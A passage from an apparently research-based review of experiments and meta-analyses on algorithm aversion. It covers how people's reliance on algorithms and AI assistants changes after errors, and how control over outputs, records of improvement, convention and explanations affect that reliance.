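Participants did not reduce the weight they gave good advice under either label, and they reduced the weight they gave poor advice by similar amounts under both (0.17 for the algorithm and 0.15 for the colleague). The label mattered only when the adviser was about as accurate as the participant. Participants then cut the colleague's weight by more than a third and left the algorithm's almost unchanged. Averaging one's own forecast with an equally accurate one is sensible, so participants advised by the algorithm behaved more rationally.

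Daschner and Obermaier had predicted that people would punish an algorithm's errors more than a person's because, like Dietvorst and colleagues, they reasoned that people expect near-perfection from machines. Participants did expect more of the algorithm, guessing that it would be off by 8.5% on average and the colleague by 10.9%. The advice was off by 10.70%, so the colleague performed as expected and the algorithm did worse than expected. But participants reduced the weight they gave to the colleague's advice but not to the algorithm's.

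In the same group, stated trust in both advisers fell by about the same amount after a mediocre forecast. On a seven-point scale, participants' belief that the adviser was trustworthy fell from 5.09 to 3.65 for the algorithm and from 4.85 to 3.35 for the colleague. Participants nevertheless continued to use the algorithm's advice.

The statistical support for this appreciation is thin. Each combination of label and accuracy had only about 65 people. The difference between the two changes in weight was 0.145, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.290, and a test of whether the effect of the label depended on accuracy was not significant (p = 0.107). It is safer to conclude only that, after one disappointing result, people showed no sign of punishing the algorithm more than the colleague at any of the three levels of accuracy.

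Prahl and Van Swol found a harsher reaction to the automated adviser. Daschner and Obermaier suggest that participants in that study may have reacted to a sudden break in a consistent record, not to bad advice as such. In the German experiment, the adviser had made only one forecast, so there was no record to break. If they are right, an assistant that fails after months of good work could lose more trust than one that makes the same mistake on its first day.

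### Pooled results and what changes their sign

The meta-analyses help explain why individual experiments disagree. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed compared with humans in each decision context, and how much the task seemed to need personalizing. Where AI seemed more capable and personalizing seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other contexts they preferred humans (d = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37).

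People prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the task needs no tailoring. With outliers removed, the average effect was −0.43 when AI seemed more capable but people wanted tailoring, and −0.47 when the task needed no tailoring but AI seemed less capable. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples of tasks in which people prefer AI. The simpler idea that people trust machines with logic and humans with feelings works less well. When the researchers sorted the same studies by how analytical and how emotional the tasks were, they could not reliably predict when people would prefer AI.

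Even for the favourable tasks, a new study could find mild aversion. In the same outlier-free analysis, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80% of future results for these tasks will fall between −0.14 and 0.67. Appreciation was also stronger in studies that asked about attitudes than in those that observed behaviour, which is a reason for caution about how much reliance it produces.

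The other large analysis is *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), by Zehnle and colleagues. Its average effect was −0.21, and part of the apparent conflict with Logg's results comes from whom the AI was compared with. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the analysis, 355 of the 440 effects came from comparing AI with a human expert, and their average was −0.27. The average for the 83 comparisons with a non-expert was 0.01. Logg's human advisers were mostly ordinary participants, and she and her colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm.

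Responses also varied with the AI's performance. The average response was −0.53 where studies presented the AI as worse than the human, −0.23 where they presented it as equal, and −0.11 where they presented it as better, though the last figure was not clearly different from zero. The AI's level of autonomy is more relevant to assistants. People responded more negatively to systems that the coders classed as having extensive autonomy (−0.28) than to those with limited autonomy (−0.05). This suggests that some users are wary of an assistant that acts on its own even before it makes a mistake.

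Aversion has also weakened over time, from an average of −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. For people's judgments of performance and competence, the recent average was 0.02, effectively no aversion. The pooled articles end in 2023, so they cover few, if any, of the assistants that now carry out long tasks on a user's computer.

Two narrower analyses are consistent with this. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 marketing studies and found that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value their performance. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues) found negative reactions on measures such as fairness and trust across 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People may well want somebody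 to consider their individual case in decisions about hiring and promotion.

Neither of the two large analyses reports how many of its pooled studies showed people an error first, because neither coded for it. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* tested characteristics including the type of AI, the study design and national unemployment, but not whether participants had seen the AI fail. Of the 83 articles on its list, at least five examined reactions to an algorithm's errors or its measured performance. They include the 2015 paper, Prahl and Van Swol's, the German experiment and an article by Renier and colleagues on "erring algorithms". The true number is probably somewhat higher, and even these articles include groups who saw no errors. Zehnle and colleagues recorded how the AI's performance compared with the human's, but had no value for 275 of their 440 effects.

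## The case that control over the output keeps people using imperfect algorithms

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that the all-or-nothing choice in their 2015 experiments caused much of the aversion they saw. If people abandon an algorithm because they can't tolerate errors they know are coming, they should be more willing to keep using it when they can correct some of those errors. The researchers tested this in the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, their 2018 follow-up.

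Earlier research had found that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them. Dietvorst and colleagues thought that allowing adjustments might still increase use of the algorithm enough to outweigh the lost accuracy, particularly if the experimenters capped the size of the changes.

### Letting people change the forecasts

In all three studies, participants predicted the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student, such as family background, favourite subject and region. They could also use a statistical model that drew on data from thousands of students, and the researchers told them that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first two studies, participants knew the model was imperfect but decided whether to use it before seeing any of its forecasts.

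The first study tested 288 people in a university laboratory and offered a bonus of up to $5. The second tested 816 people from Mechanical Turk and offered up to 50 cents. Participants in both studies made 20 forecasts. Most chose beforehand between using their own forecasts and the model's, and the researchers varied what people who chose the model could do with its forecasts.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
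|---|---|---|
| 1 (laboratory) | None | 32% |
| 1 | Overrule 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% |
| 1 | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 2 (online) | None | 47% |
| 2 | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Letting people change the model's forecasts somewhat more than doubled the share who chose the model in the laboratory and raised it by about half online. People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model nearly as often as people who could move it by 10, and the difference was well within chance. Each online group had only about 200 people, though, so the true difference could be as large as 12 percentage points. The researchers didn't test a limit below 2 percentiles, and they acknowledge that a limit of 1 might have put more people off.

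A fourth laboratory group made no choice. They saw the model's forecast for each student and then entered whatever number they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's numbers. So people still followed the model a good deal when they were free to ignore it.

The supplement to the 2018 paper reports an experiment in which about 2,000 participants were offered forecasts from either the model or an earlier participant. The researchers described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. In both cases the odds of choosing the adviser rose by a factor of about 2.6. So control makes people readier to commit to any adviser they expect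 to make mistakes, rather than removing a penalty they apply only to machines. A user would presumably also value the chance to correct a colleague's work.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a different task. Its 280 participants, recruited through the online research panel Prolific, predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the weather and the time. The model was chosen by 47 of the 92 participants (51%) who had to take its forecasts unchanged, and by 65 of the 88 (74%) who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. The 23-point gain matches that in the 2018 online study, although the smaller sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 37 points.

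By a standard conversion, gains of this size are equal to about half a standard deviation, which is large for this field. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23.

### After people saw the results

The third study in the 2018 paper is more relevant to what happens after an error. The researchers assigned 818 people to a forecasting method for a first round of ten forecasts. Half had to use the model unchanged, a quarter could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust it freely. Everyone then learned the forecasts' average error and their own earnings. For a second round, they chose among their own forecasts, the unchanged model and an adjustable version of the model.

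Before seeing their results, people who could adjust the model were clearly more satisfied with their method than people who could not. They were only slightly more confident that the method had worked well, and that difference was not significant. People limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those with no limit.

After seeing the results, more than 80% of people in every group chose to keep using the model in some form, and 11% to 19% chose to rely on their own forecasts alone. The most popular choice in every group was to adjust the model. 30% of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged in that round. At the end of the study, people who had started with control also rated the model better relative to themselves, in both confidence and estimated error.

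One explanation for the gap between 30% and 12% has little to do with control. People with the unchanged model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no evidence of how badly they would have done. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that this may have made these participants favour their own judgment.

The study also has no group that could choose only between the unchanged model and their own forecasts after the first round, so it cannot show how many people kept using the model because they could adjust it. The 2015 experiments offered only that choice, and in the largest one, 43% of people who had seen the model's record chose the model. The gap between that figure and the more than 80% in the 2018 study may reflect the adjustable option, but the tasks differed, and the 2018 feedback was a single average, which is easier to dismiss than a list of misses with the true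 answers beside them.

An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* made the stronger claim that being able to adjust an algorithm keeps people from losing confidence in it after it errs. The published abstract does not repeat this claim. Participants' ratings after the feedback appear only in a supplement, because participants had by then also read about two other forecasting methods, and the researchers could not tell whether the feedback or those descriptions had changed their answers. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people who can adjust a model like the arrangement more and keep choosing the model, though the model's errors may still affect them.

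### What people's changes cost

In the first round of that study, where the researchers assigned the methods at random, the unchanged model was the most accurate. Forecasts with changes of up to 10 percentiles were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Forecasts that people could change freely were significantly less accurate, though this cost people only about a cent of their bonus.

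The second round gives a fuller picture, but people had chosen their own methods, so some of the differences may reflect who chose what.

| Method in the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Small adjustments to the model's forecasts did not measurably reduce accuracy. Unlimited adjustments added about 2 percentiles of error, while refusing the model added more than 6. Letting people adjust the forecasts, even when they make some worse, can therefore raise overall accuracy if it keeps them using the model.

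The sums are simple. Suppose that 47% of people would use an unchangeable model and 70% an adjustable one, as in the second study, and that everyone else forecasts alone. With the errors in the table, the average error for the whole group is

- unchangeable model: 0.47 × 18.20 + 0.53 × 24.50 = 21.5
- adjustable by up to 10: 0.70 × 17.90 + 0.30 × 24.50 = 19.9
- freely adjustable: 0.70 × 20.25 + 0.30 × 24.50 = 21.5

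Letting people adjust the model's forecasts improves the group's accuracy by about 1.6 percentiles if the size of the adjustments is limited. Without a limit, people's changes worsen the forecasts enough to cancel the benefit of more people using the model. Free adjustment looks better when everyone has to see the model's forecast, as in the first study. In that study, people who could adjust freely were more accurate as a group than those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, and none of the free adjusters had an average error above 28 percentiles.

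All of this assumes that people can refuse the algorithm. An employer who could make staff use the model's forecasts unchanged would get forecasts at least as good as if staff could adjust them freely, and probably better, but the staff would be less satisfied.

The loss of accuracy was larger in the bicycle task. The model's average error was about 80 bicycles, and people who could change its forecasts freely were off by 100, a quarter more. They still did much better than the group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, whose average error was 128. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its forecasts. They seem to have started from its forecasts and corrected some of its shortcomings.

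*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) provides less encouraging evidence. The study gave the maths-test task to 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, after reading that the two were equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time when the recommendation automatically became the final answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

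Their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. People were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors than those with small ones, and when they did change a badly wrong recommendation, they tended to change it by less. They received no feedback and knew nothing about the students that the model did not, so they had little chance of telling a bad recommendation from a good one. Similarly, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected participants' judgments of defendants, even though participants made the judgments themselves.

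Dietvorst and colleagues argue for tight limits on adjustments, but they note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have information the algorithm lacks. Someone who checks an assistant's work on her own computer is usually in this position, because she knows which script depends on which folder and the assistant may not.

### What people want from control

People might want control to guard against the algorithm's worst errors, because they like making changes, or simply because they dislike having no say. Sunstein and Gaffe, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), include a desire for agency among the causes of aversion. The experiments partly separate these explanations.

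The amount of control barely affected how many people chose the algorithm, though it should have mattered if they wanted control to protect themselves against large errors. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles does little when it is off by 40. Such adjustments can change a person's average error by at most 2 percentiles, which under the second study's payment rule could change their bonus by no more than 10 cents. In the first study, the right to completely overrule ten forecasts gave much better protection against the worst errors than the right to adjust every forecast by 10 percentiles, but it led no more people to choose the algorithm.

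This does not rule out insurance as a motive, because participants may not have realized how little protection they were getting. They were offered the model's forecasts with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles "if need be", which may have sounded like more protection than it was. The Zurich participants' poor performance does not count against this motive either, because people can want the option to correct a model's errors and then fail to use it when it would help.

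People in the first two studies chose the model before adjusting any forecasts, so the experience of adjusting cannot explain their choices, though they might have looked forward to it. They did use the power once they had it. According to the earlier draft, people who could overrule ten forecasts overruled 8.5 on average, and 39% used all ten. But when the size of adjustments was limited, people did not use their full allowance on average. In the second study, those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by an average of 5.0, those allowed 5 moved them by 2.6, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3.

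The remaining explanation is that people dislike having no say, which fits the finding that even tiny allowances for changing the output work. A sharper test is to give people influence unrelated to correcting errors, such as process control, a say in how the algorithm is built. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared process control with outcome control among participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Some could choose the algorithm that would learn from the data, and others could change which facts it used.

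Choosing the learning algorithm reduced aversion even though it gave people no power over any forecast, which is hard to explain as a wish to guard against individual errors. Changing the inputs did not help, though it should have if people simply wanted to be involved. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one of them, so perhaps one sign of having a say is enough. Those who chose the learning algorithm may also have believed they had picked a better one, and so responded to expected accuracy rather than control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a discussion of forecasting software, offers some support for giving people this choice. It reports that letting people select the model can increase their satisfaction and reduce later adjustments. People are often good at avoiding the worst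 model, even if they do not always find the best one.

Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the earlier experiment on outcome control and only partly confirmed its results. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a shorter account of the same work, they discuss how hard it is to replicate such studies with online participants. The benefit of outcome control was therefore clear in the bicycle experiment but less clear in theirs.

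If people value control for its own sake, they should value it in every kind of decision. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested this in three experiments of about 210 people each. Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each was described as either leaving the participant the final say or making the decision for them, and the descriptions also varied how good the result was likely to be.

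In an imagined stock-market investment, an algorithm scored half a point higher when people had the final say (3.99 against 3.49), and 2.4 points higher when it offered a 21% return instead of 3%. When participants invested a real pound, having the final say made no detectable difference. In an imagined dating service, it raised the score by 1.7 points, more than the 1.3 points gained by increasing match accuracy from 75% to 95%. Control over the human expert's decisions had a similar effect in each case.

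So control is more valuable in some decisions than in others. A person has no useful knowledge to add to a one-minute trade, but she does know something about whom she would like to meet. This suggests that people want the final say where they trust their own judgment of the result, a motive somewhere between insurance and a plain need for agency. Only a pound was at stake, so larger sums might change the result. How someone likes her files arranged is arguably closer to the dating case than to the trade.

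### Editing what generative AI produces

People who work with generative AI usually have more control over the outcome than any participant in the forecasting studies, because they can rewrite or discard the whole output. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants could use an AI tool however they chose to complete their tasks. They were almost always dissatisfied with its drafts, but many still relied on them heavily, made only small edits, and felt the finished work was theirs. Others abandoned the draft early or used it very little, so the freedom to edit did not keep everyone relying on the AI. These findings come from participants' own accounts and do not show how many would have given up on drafts they could not change.

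Interviews about image editing in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) support the same conclusion. Participants generally did not think that handing over part of the work meant giving up control, as long as they could inspect the result and then adjust or reject it. One described the AI's contribution as "a task I assign" and felt in control of it. But how much control participants felt depended on how much the tool let them adjust.

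Some of them also wanted a say over whether the AI acted at all. One thought it important "that you can turn it off completely", because a constant stream of suggestions might subtly steer the editing. The forecasting experiments did not test control over whether an AI may act unasked, and an undo button does not provide it.

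## Whether signs of learning, familiarity and explanations soften the reaction

Some researchers have changed what people know about an algorithm without changing their control over its output. They have varied whether the algorithm seems to improve, whether it is the usual way of doing the job, and whether people can see how it works. If such information changes how people respond to mistakes, their response is not a fixed reaction to machines.

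### Reading that an algorithm learns

Participants in the 2015 experiments thought that people, unlike models, learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested whether correcting that belief makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In one study, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits for an online service and got 80% of them right. On seven-point scales, they trusted the algorithm less than the psychologist (4.62 against 4.99) and thought it much less able to learn from its mistakes (4.48 against 5.77).

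In the next study, 400 people read either the same flat record or an improving one, with 60% correct in the first three months, 70% in the first six and 80% in the first year. The improving record raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00. Trust in the psychologist barely differed (4.96 and 4.97), presumably because people already assumed that psychologists learn.

Another 300 people chose between a psychologist's and an algorithm's evaluation of another participant's personality, with a chance of a $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. They knew nothing about the psychologist's record.

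| What participants read about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| No record | 26.7% |
| 80% correct | 50.5% |
| 60%, then 70%, then 80% correct | 66.3% |

The largest gain came from showing participants any record, even one with an error in every five judgments. Reich and colleagues had not predicted this. Participants who saw no record probably expected accuracy below 80%, whereas people in the 2015 airline task had expected far better performance than they then saw. The same kind of record can therefore attract people or put them off, depending on what they expected.

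A record of improvement added another 16 points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 29). But the improving algorithm was also a better one. If it was right 70% of the time over the first six months and 80% over the whole year, and made as many judgments in each half, it must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half, so people may have chosen it for its current accuracy.

The final study partly answers this objection. About 400 people read the sales record of an algorithm that selected pictures for an online gallery. One group read that it had steadily sold 65% of its selections over two years, and the other that its rate had climbed from 55% to 60% to 65%. The improving algorithm was therefore no better at the end and worse on average. On a scale from 0 (prefer a human curator) to 100 (prefer the algorithm), the average was 47.7 for the improving algorithm and 41.0 for the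 steady one. The difference was statistically significant but only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and both groups still leaned towards the curator on average.

Reich and colleagues also tried changing only the software's name. Another 200 people could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to the software. When the software was called an "algorithm", 43.6% left the judgment to it, compared with 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". Nobody in this study read about any errors, so it measures initial reliance. The longer name may also have suggested a more advanced product, even to people who didn't think about learning. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test which part of the phrase mattered.

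*Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) tested a "learning" label on algorithms in five studies with 1,167 people, who had money at stake in financial and health-related tasks. People used the labelled algorithms more than the others. Once the advice passed a threshold of accuracy, further gains in accuracy also increased use of the labelled algorithms more than use of the others. The label therefore seems to help most when an algorithm is already doing well, which makes it less promising for one that has just failed.

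### Watching an algorithm improve

Participants in those studies by Reich and colleagues read about errors as percentages and never saw one happen. In *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 452 participants saw errors happen. They imagined managing a call centre and forecast the number of calls on particular days, using six facts such as the weekday, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. They made eight practice forecasts, seeing the true number after each, and then a ninth that affected their pay. For the ninth, they received advice from either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and the researchers measured how much weight they gave it.

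Some groups saw the adviser's forecasts throughout practice, while others got no advice until the ninth round. Some of the groups that saw practice forecasts had an adviser whose errors stayed fairly steady, averaging 5.5%. The rest had one whose errors shrank from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. The two advisers were equally accurate by the eighth round, but the improving one had a larger average error (6.3%).

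| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight on the expert's advice | Weight on the software's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Eight forecasts with steady errors | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Eight forecasts with shrinking errors | 0.55 | 0.64 |

This design allows the comparison needed to show aversion after error, although it compares different groups rather than the same people over time. Seeing steady errors lowered the weight people gave the software's advice by 0.35 and slightly raised the weight they gave the expert's. The difference between those changes was 0.41 (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.76), so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The software's loss was about two-thirds smaller among people who saw it improve, even though the improving software's first forecast was the worst that anyone saw.

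Part of the drop in reliance on the software was a sensible correction. In a pilot study, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the steady adviser's, so the best weight to give the adviser's forecast was probably about 0.5. People who had never seen the software perform relied on it too much, and people who had seen its steady errors relied on it slightly too little. Reliance on an expert with the same record did not drop, which is the sign of aversion.

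Berger and colleagues excluded 184 of the 636 people who finished the experiment, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering unusually quickly or slowly. They also kept weights below 0 and above 1, so a few extreme answers could have moved the averages in groups of only 68 to 89 people. Their improving adviser got better in every round, whereas a real system may have setbacks. The researchers do not know how bad an adviser's early performance can be before people give up on it altogether.

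### Being the usual way of doing the job

People may also judge a new method more harshly than an established one. Humans are the established option in most comparisons, so some apparent aversion to algorithms could be aversion to whichever option is less usual. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this idea with two invented cases, about college admissions (594 people) and loudspeaker quality control (605 people).

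Participants read that an organisation had relied on either a person or an algorithm for ten years, that about 85% of similar organisations did the same, and that the field depended on that method. They then read about a single test in which either the usual method or the alternative did badly. In the admissions case, the tested method missed 16 of the 30 students who had gone on to fail, and in the other case it missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers. Participants did not learn how the untested method would have done.

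When people usually handled admissions, participants judged an algorithm's failure more serious than a person's (5.01 against 4.23 on a six-point scale). When an algorithm usually handled them, the gap was less than half as large (4.91 against 4.60). Which method was usual had a bigger effect on the method participants recommended for the next five years. The table shows the share who recommended the method that had just failed.

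| Case | Usual method | Recommended the person after the person failed | Recommended the algorithm after the algorithm failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Person | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Person | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

Tariq and colleagues conclude that making the algorithm the conventional method removed the bias in the admissions case and reversed it in the loudspeaker case. But each comparison is between an established method and a new one, so when the algorithm was the usual method, being established gave it an advantage over the person who failed.

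A fairer test is to compare a person and an algorithm in the same position. In the admissions case, 55% still recommended an established person after a failure, but only 19% recommended an established algorithm. For loudspeakers the figures were 48% and 31%. For newcomers, they were 18% for the person and 11% for the algorithm in admissions, and 7% and 6% for loudspeakers. The established algorithm for loudspeakers did better than the new person, so being the convention can outweigh the bias against algorithms. These results do not show that it removes the bias, because the algorithm never did better than a person in the same position.

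The retention results also need careful reading, because the researchers asked whether the organisation should keep its usual method even when the rival method had failed. In those cases they reversed the scores, counting a strong wish to keep the usual method as a strong wish not to keep the rival. On the reversed scores, people preferred to retain whichever method was usual, including the algorithm. Much of that result comes from the wording of the question, since an organisation cannot retain a method it never used.

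With the reversal undone, support for keeping the established admissions officer was 5.1 out of 6 when the rival algorithm had failed and 3.6 when the officer had. For an established algorithm, the corresponding scores were 4.5 and 3.0. In both cases, support was about 1.5 points lower when the established method had failed. In the loudspeaker case, the difference was 1.9 points for the person and 2.4 for the algorithm. An established algorithm that fails is thus no better protected than an established person, and perhaps slightly worse.

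All these participants judged short fictional cases, with no money at stake and no experience using the algorithm. Tariq and colleagues did not preregister either study. They note that participants may have assumed a method in use for ten years must work well, or that replacing it would be expensive, and either belief would make keeping it reasonable. A working paper, *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, also links people's willingness to use an algorithm to whether they hear that few or many others have adopted it.

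For AI assistants, the convention may differ by task. Tariq and colleagues point out that someone used to AI for navigation may still resist it for writing. A programmer whose whole team uses an assistant to write code might therefore tolerate its coding mistakes but be much less patient when it handles her email.

### Seeing how an algorithm works

The bicycle-rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues tested explanations as well as adjustable forecasts. The model started from a baseline and added a separate effect for each of six facts, including the temperature, the humidity and the time of day:

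predicted rentals = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of humidity + … + effect of time of day

Because the effects are separate, a simple graph can show each one. About half the participants saw these graphs before deciding whether to use the model, and the others were not shown how it worked. Bohlen and colleagues preregistered the study and expected the graphs to increase use of the model, even among people who could not adjust its forecasts.

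The graphs had little apparent effect. Of the 97 people who saw them and had to choose, 62 (64%) chose the model, against 50 of the 83 who did not (60%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +18 points, so a useful gain is still possible, though the estimated gain is much smaller than the 23 points from letting people adjust the forecasts. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors (109 bicycles against 116), but that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect a difference in accuracy of that size.

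Bohlen and colleagues suggest that reading graphs takes effort and brings no immediate benefit. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not measure how closely anyone studied them. In earlier work that the paper cites, Yeomans and colleagues found less aversion when people could understand an algorithm's reasoning, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, interpretable model than an opaque one.

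Participants knew the model's average error but made their choice before seeing any of its mistakes. The experiment therefore tests whether an explanation makes people more willing to choose an imperfect model, not whether it reassures someone who has just seen the model fail.

### What can change after an error

In none of these experiments did people first rely on an algorithm, then see it fail, and only then receive the reassuring information. Reich's participants read about the errors and the improvement together, and Tariq's learned which method was usual before hearing about the failure. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well such information would repair trust after a failure.

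Evidence of past improvement is the easiest kind to supply after an error. Berger and colleagues recommend regular reports comparing a system's current performance with its earlier performance, and a developer could send one at any time if the system really has improved. Changing the system's name is even easier, but it gives the user little idea whether the same mistake will happen again. "Machine learning" describes both systems trained once before release and systems that keep learning while people use them, but only the second kind could learn from the error the user has just seen.

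Watching an algorithm improve takes longer, and the user has to keep using it. Berger's participants had to go through seven more forecasts after the first bad one. The user whose assistant broke her script can stop delegating after one failure, and then she will never see whether the assistant would leave her folders alone next time.

Convention mostly has to be established before a failure, because an announcement afterward cannot create ten years of use. A manager could still tell a disappointed user that most of her colleagues rely on the same assistant. But Tariq and colleagues combined long use, popularity and dependence in one description, so their results do not show whether popularity alone would be enough.

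Bohlen and colleagues tested general explanations of how an algorithm works only before an error, although these can also be given afterwards. An explanation of a particular error can come only after it, and may not reassure the user. Learning that the assistant moved the files because it misread one unusual instruction might persuade her to keep it, but learning that it reorganises any folder it classifies as untidy would give her more reason to restrict it.

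## How far one error should and does lower reliance

Records of improvement and explanations can only soften people's reaction to a failure, so it helps to know how much one failure should lower reliance. The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues do not settle this, because participants who watched the model saw 10 or 15 of its forecasts before they chose. A simple calculation gives a benchmark for people's reactions in newer experiments.

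### What a record of successes predicts

Suppose a user estimates her assistant's reliability as the share of its tasks that went well. If nine of its first ten tasks went well, her estimate is 0.90, and a failure on the next task lowers it to 9/11 = 0.82. If 90 of its first 100 tasks had gone well, the same failure would lower her estimate only to 90/101 = 0.89.

A new user has no record and must start with a guess. She can treat the guess as if she had already seen a certain number of results. If her first guess is 0.90 and she gives it the weight of a single result, one failure takes her to 0.90/2 = 0.45. For an estimate that rests on n results, whether real or imagined, the rule after a failure is

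new estimate = old estimate × n / (n + 1).

A failure lowers a high estimate much more than a success raises it. After 9 successes in 10 attempts, a tenth success would have raised the estimate from 0.90 to 0.91, while the failure lowered it to 0.82. Getting back to 0.90 would then take nine successes in a row. Someone who reacts strongly to a failure and hardly notices a success is therefore not necessarily biased.

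The rule assumes that tasks are alike, that the assistant's reliability stays the same, and that all failures are equally informative. None of this is quite true of real assistants. If the user discovers that the assistant fails on any file with an unusual format, she should lower her estimate of its reliability a lot for those files and hardly at all for the rest.

### The point at which delegation stops paying

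Whether she should go on delegating also depends on how much time a success saves and a failure wastes. If a success saves 10 minutes, a failure wastes 60, and the assistant succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is 10p − 60(1 − p) minutes. This is positive only if p is above 60/70, or about 0.86. If an undo function cuts the time wasted by a failure to 20 minutes, the break-even point falls to 20/30, or about 0.67.

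The table applies this to three users who all put the assistant's reliability at 0.90 and then saw it fail once.

| Basis of the 0.90 estimate | Estimate after one failure | Average gain per task if a failure costs 60 minutes | Average gain per task if a failure costs 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess, worth one result | 0.45 | −28.5 minutes | −6.5 minutes |
| 9 successes in 10 | 0.82 | −2.7 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
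| 90 successes in 100 | 0.89 | 2.4 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

Without the undo function, the first two users should stop delegating and the third should continue. With it, only the new user should stop. The same failure therefore ends delegation for one person and not for another without either being biased. The user with the long record could see five failures in a row before reaching the break-even point, since 90/105 is 0.86.

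A user can also learn from a failure how long mistakes take to fix. Suppose the user with the 9-of-10 record had assumed that a mistake would take 20 minutes to fix, but the first one takes 60. Her estimate of reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and her break-even point rises from 0.67 to 0.86. She would have kept delegating after either change alone, but the two together put her estimate below the break-even point, so she stops.

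The new user's drop was large because she gave her first guess little weight. If she had given it the weight of ten results, she would have ended up at 0.82, the same as the user with a real record. Likewise, how far the inflated expectations in the 2015 airline task should have fallen depends on how firmly people held them.

### One, three or five errors in ten tasks

Few experiments vary the number of errors and then measure behaviour with money at stake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did so with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and an imaginary user's instructions, and earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The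 researchers arranged for one, three or five of the ten attempts to fail, then showed participants a summary of the results.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. For each diagram, they named the most they would pay, and the researchers drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, wrote instructions for the tool and earned 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Because the random draw sets the price, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

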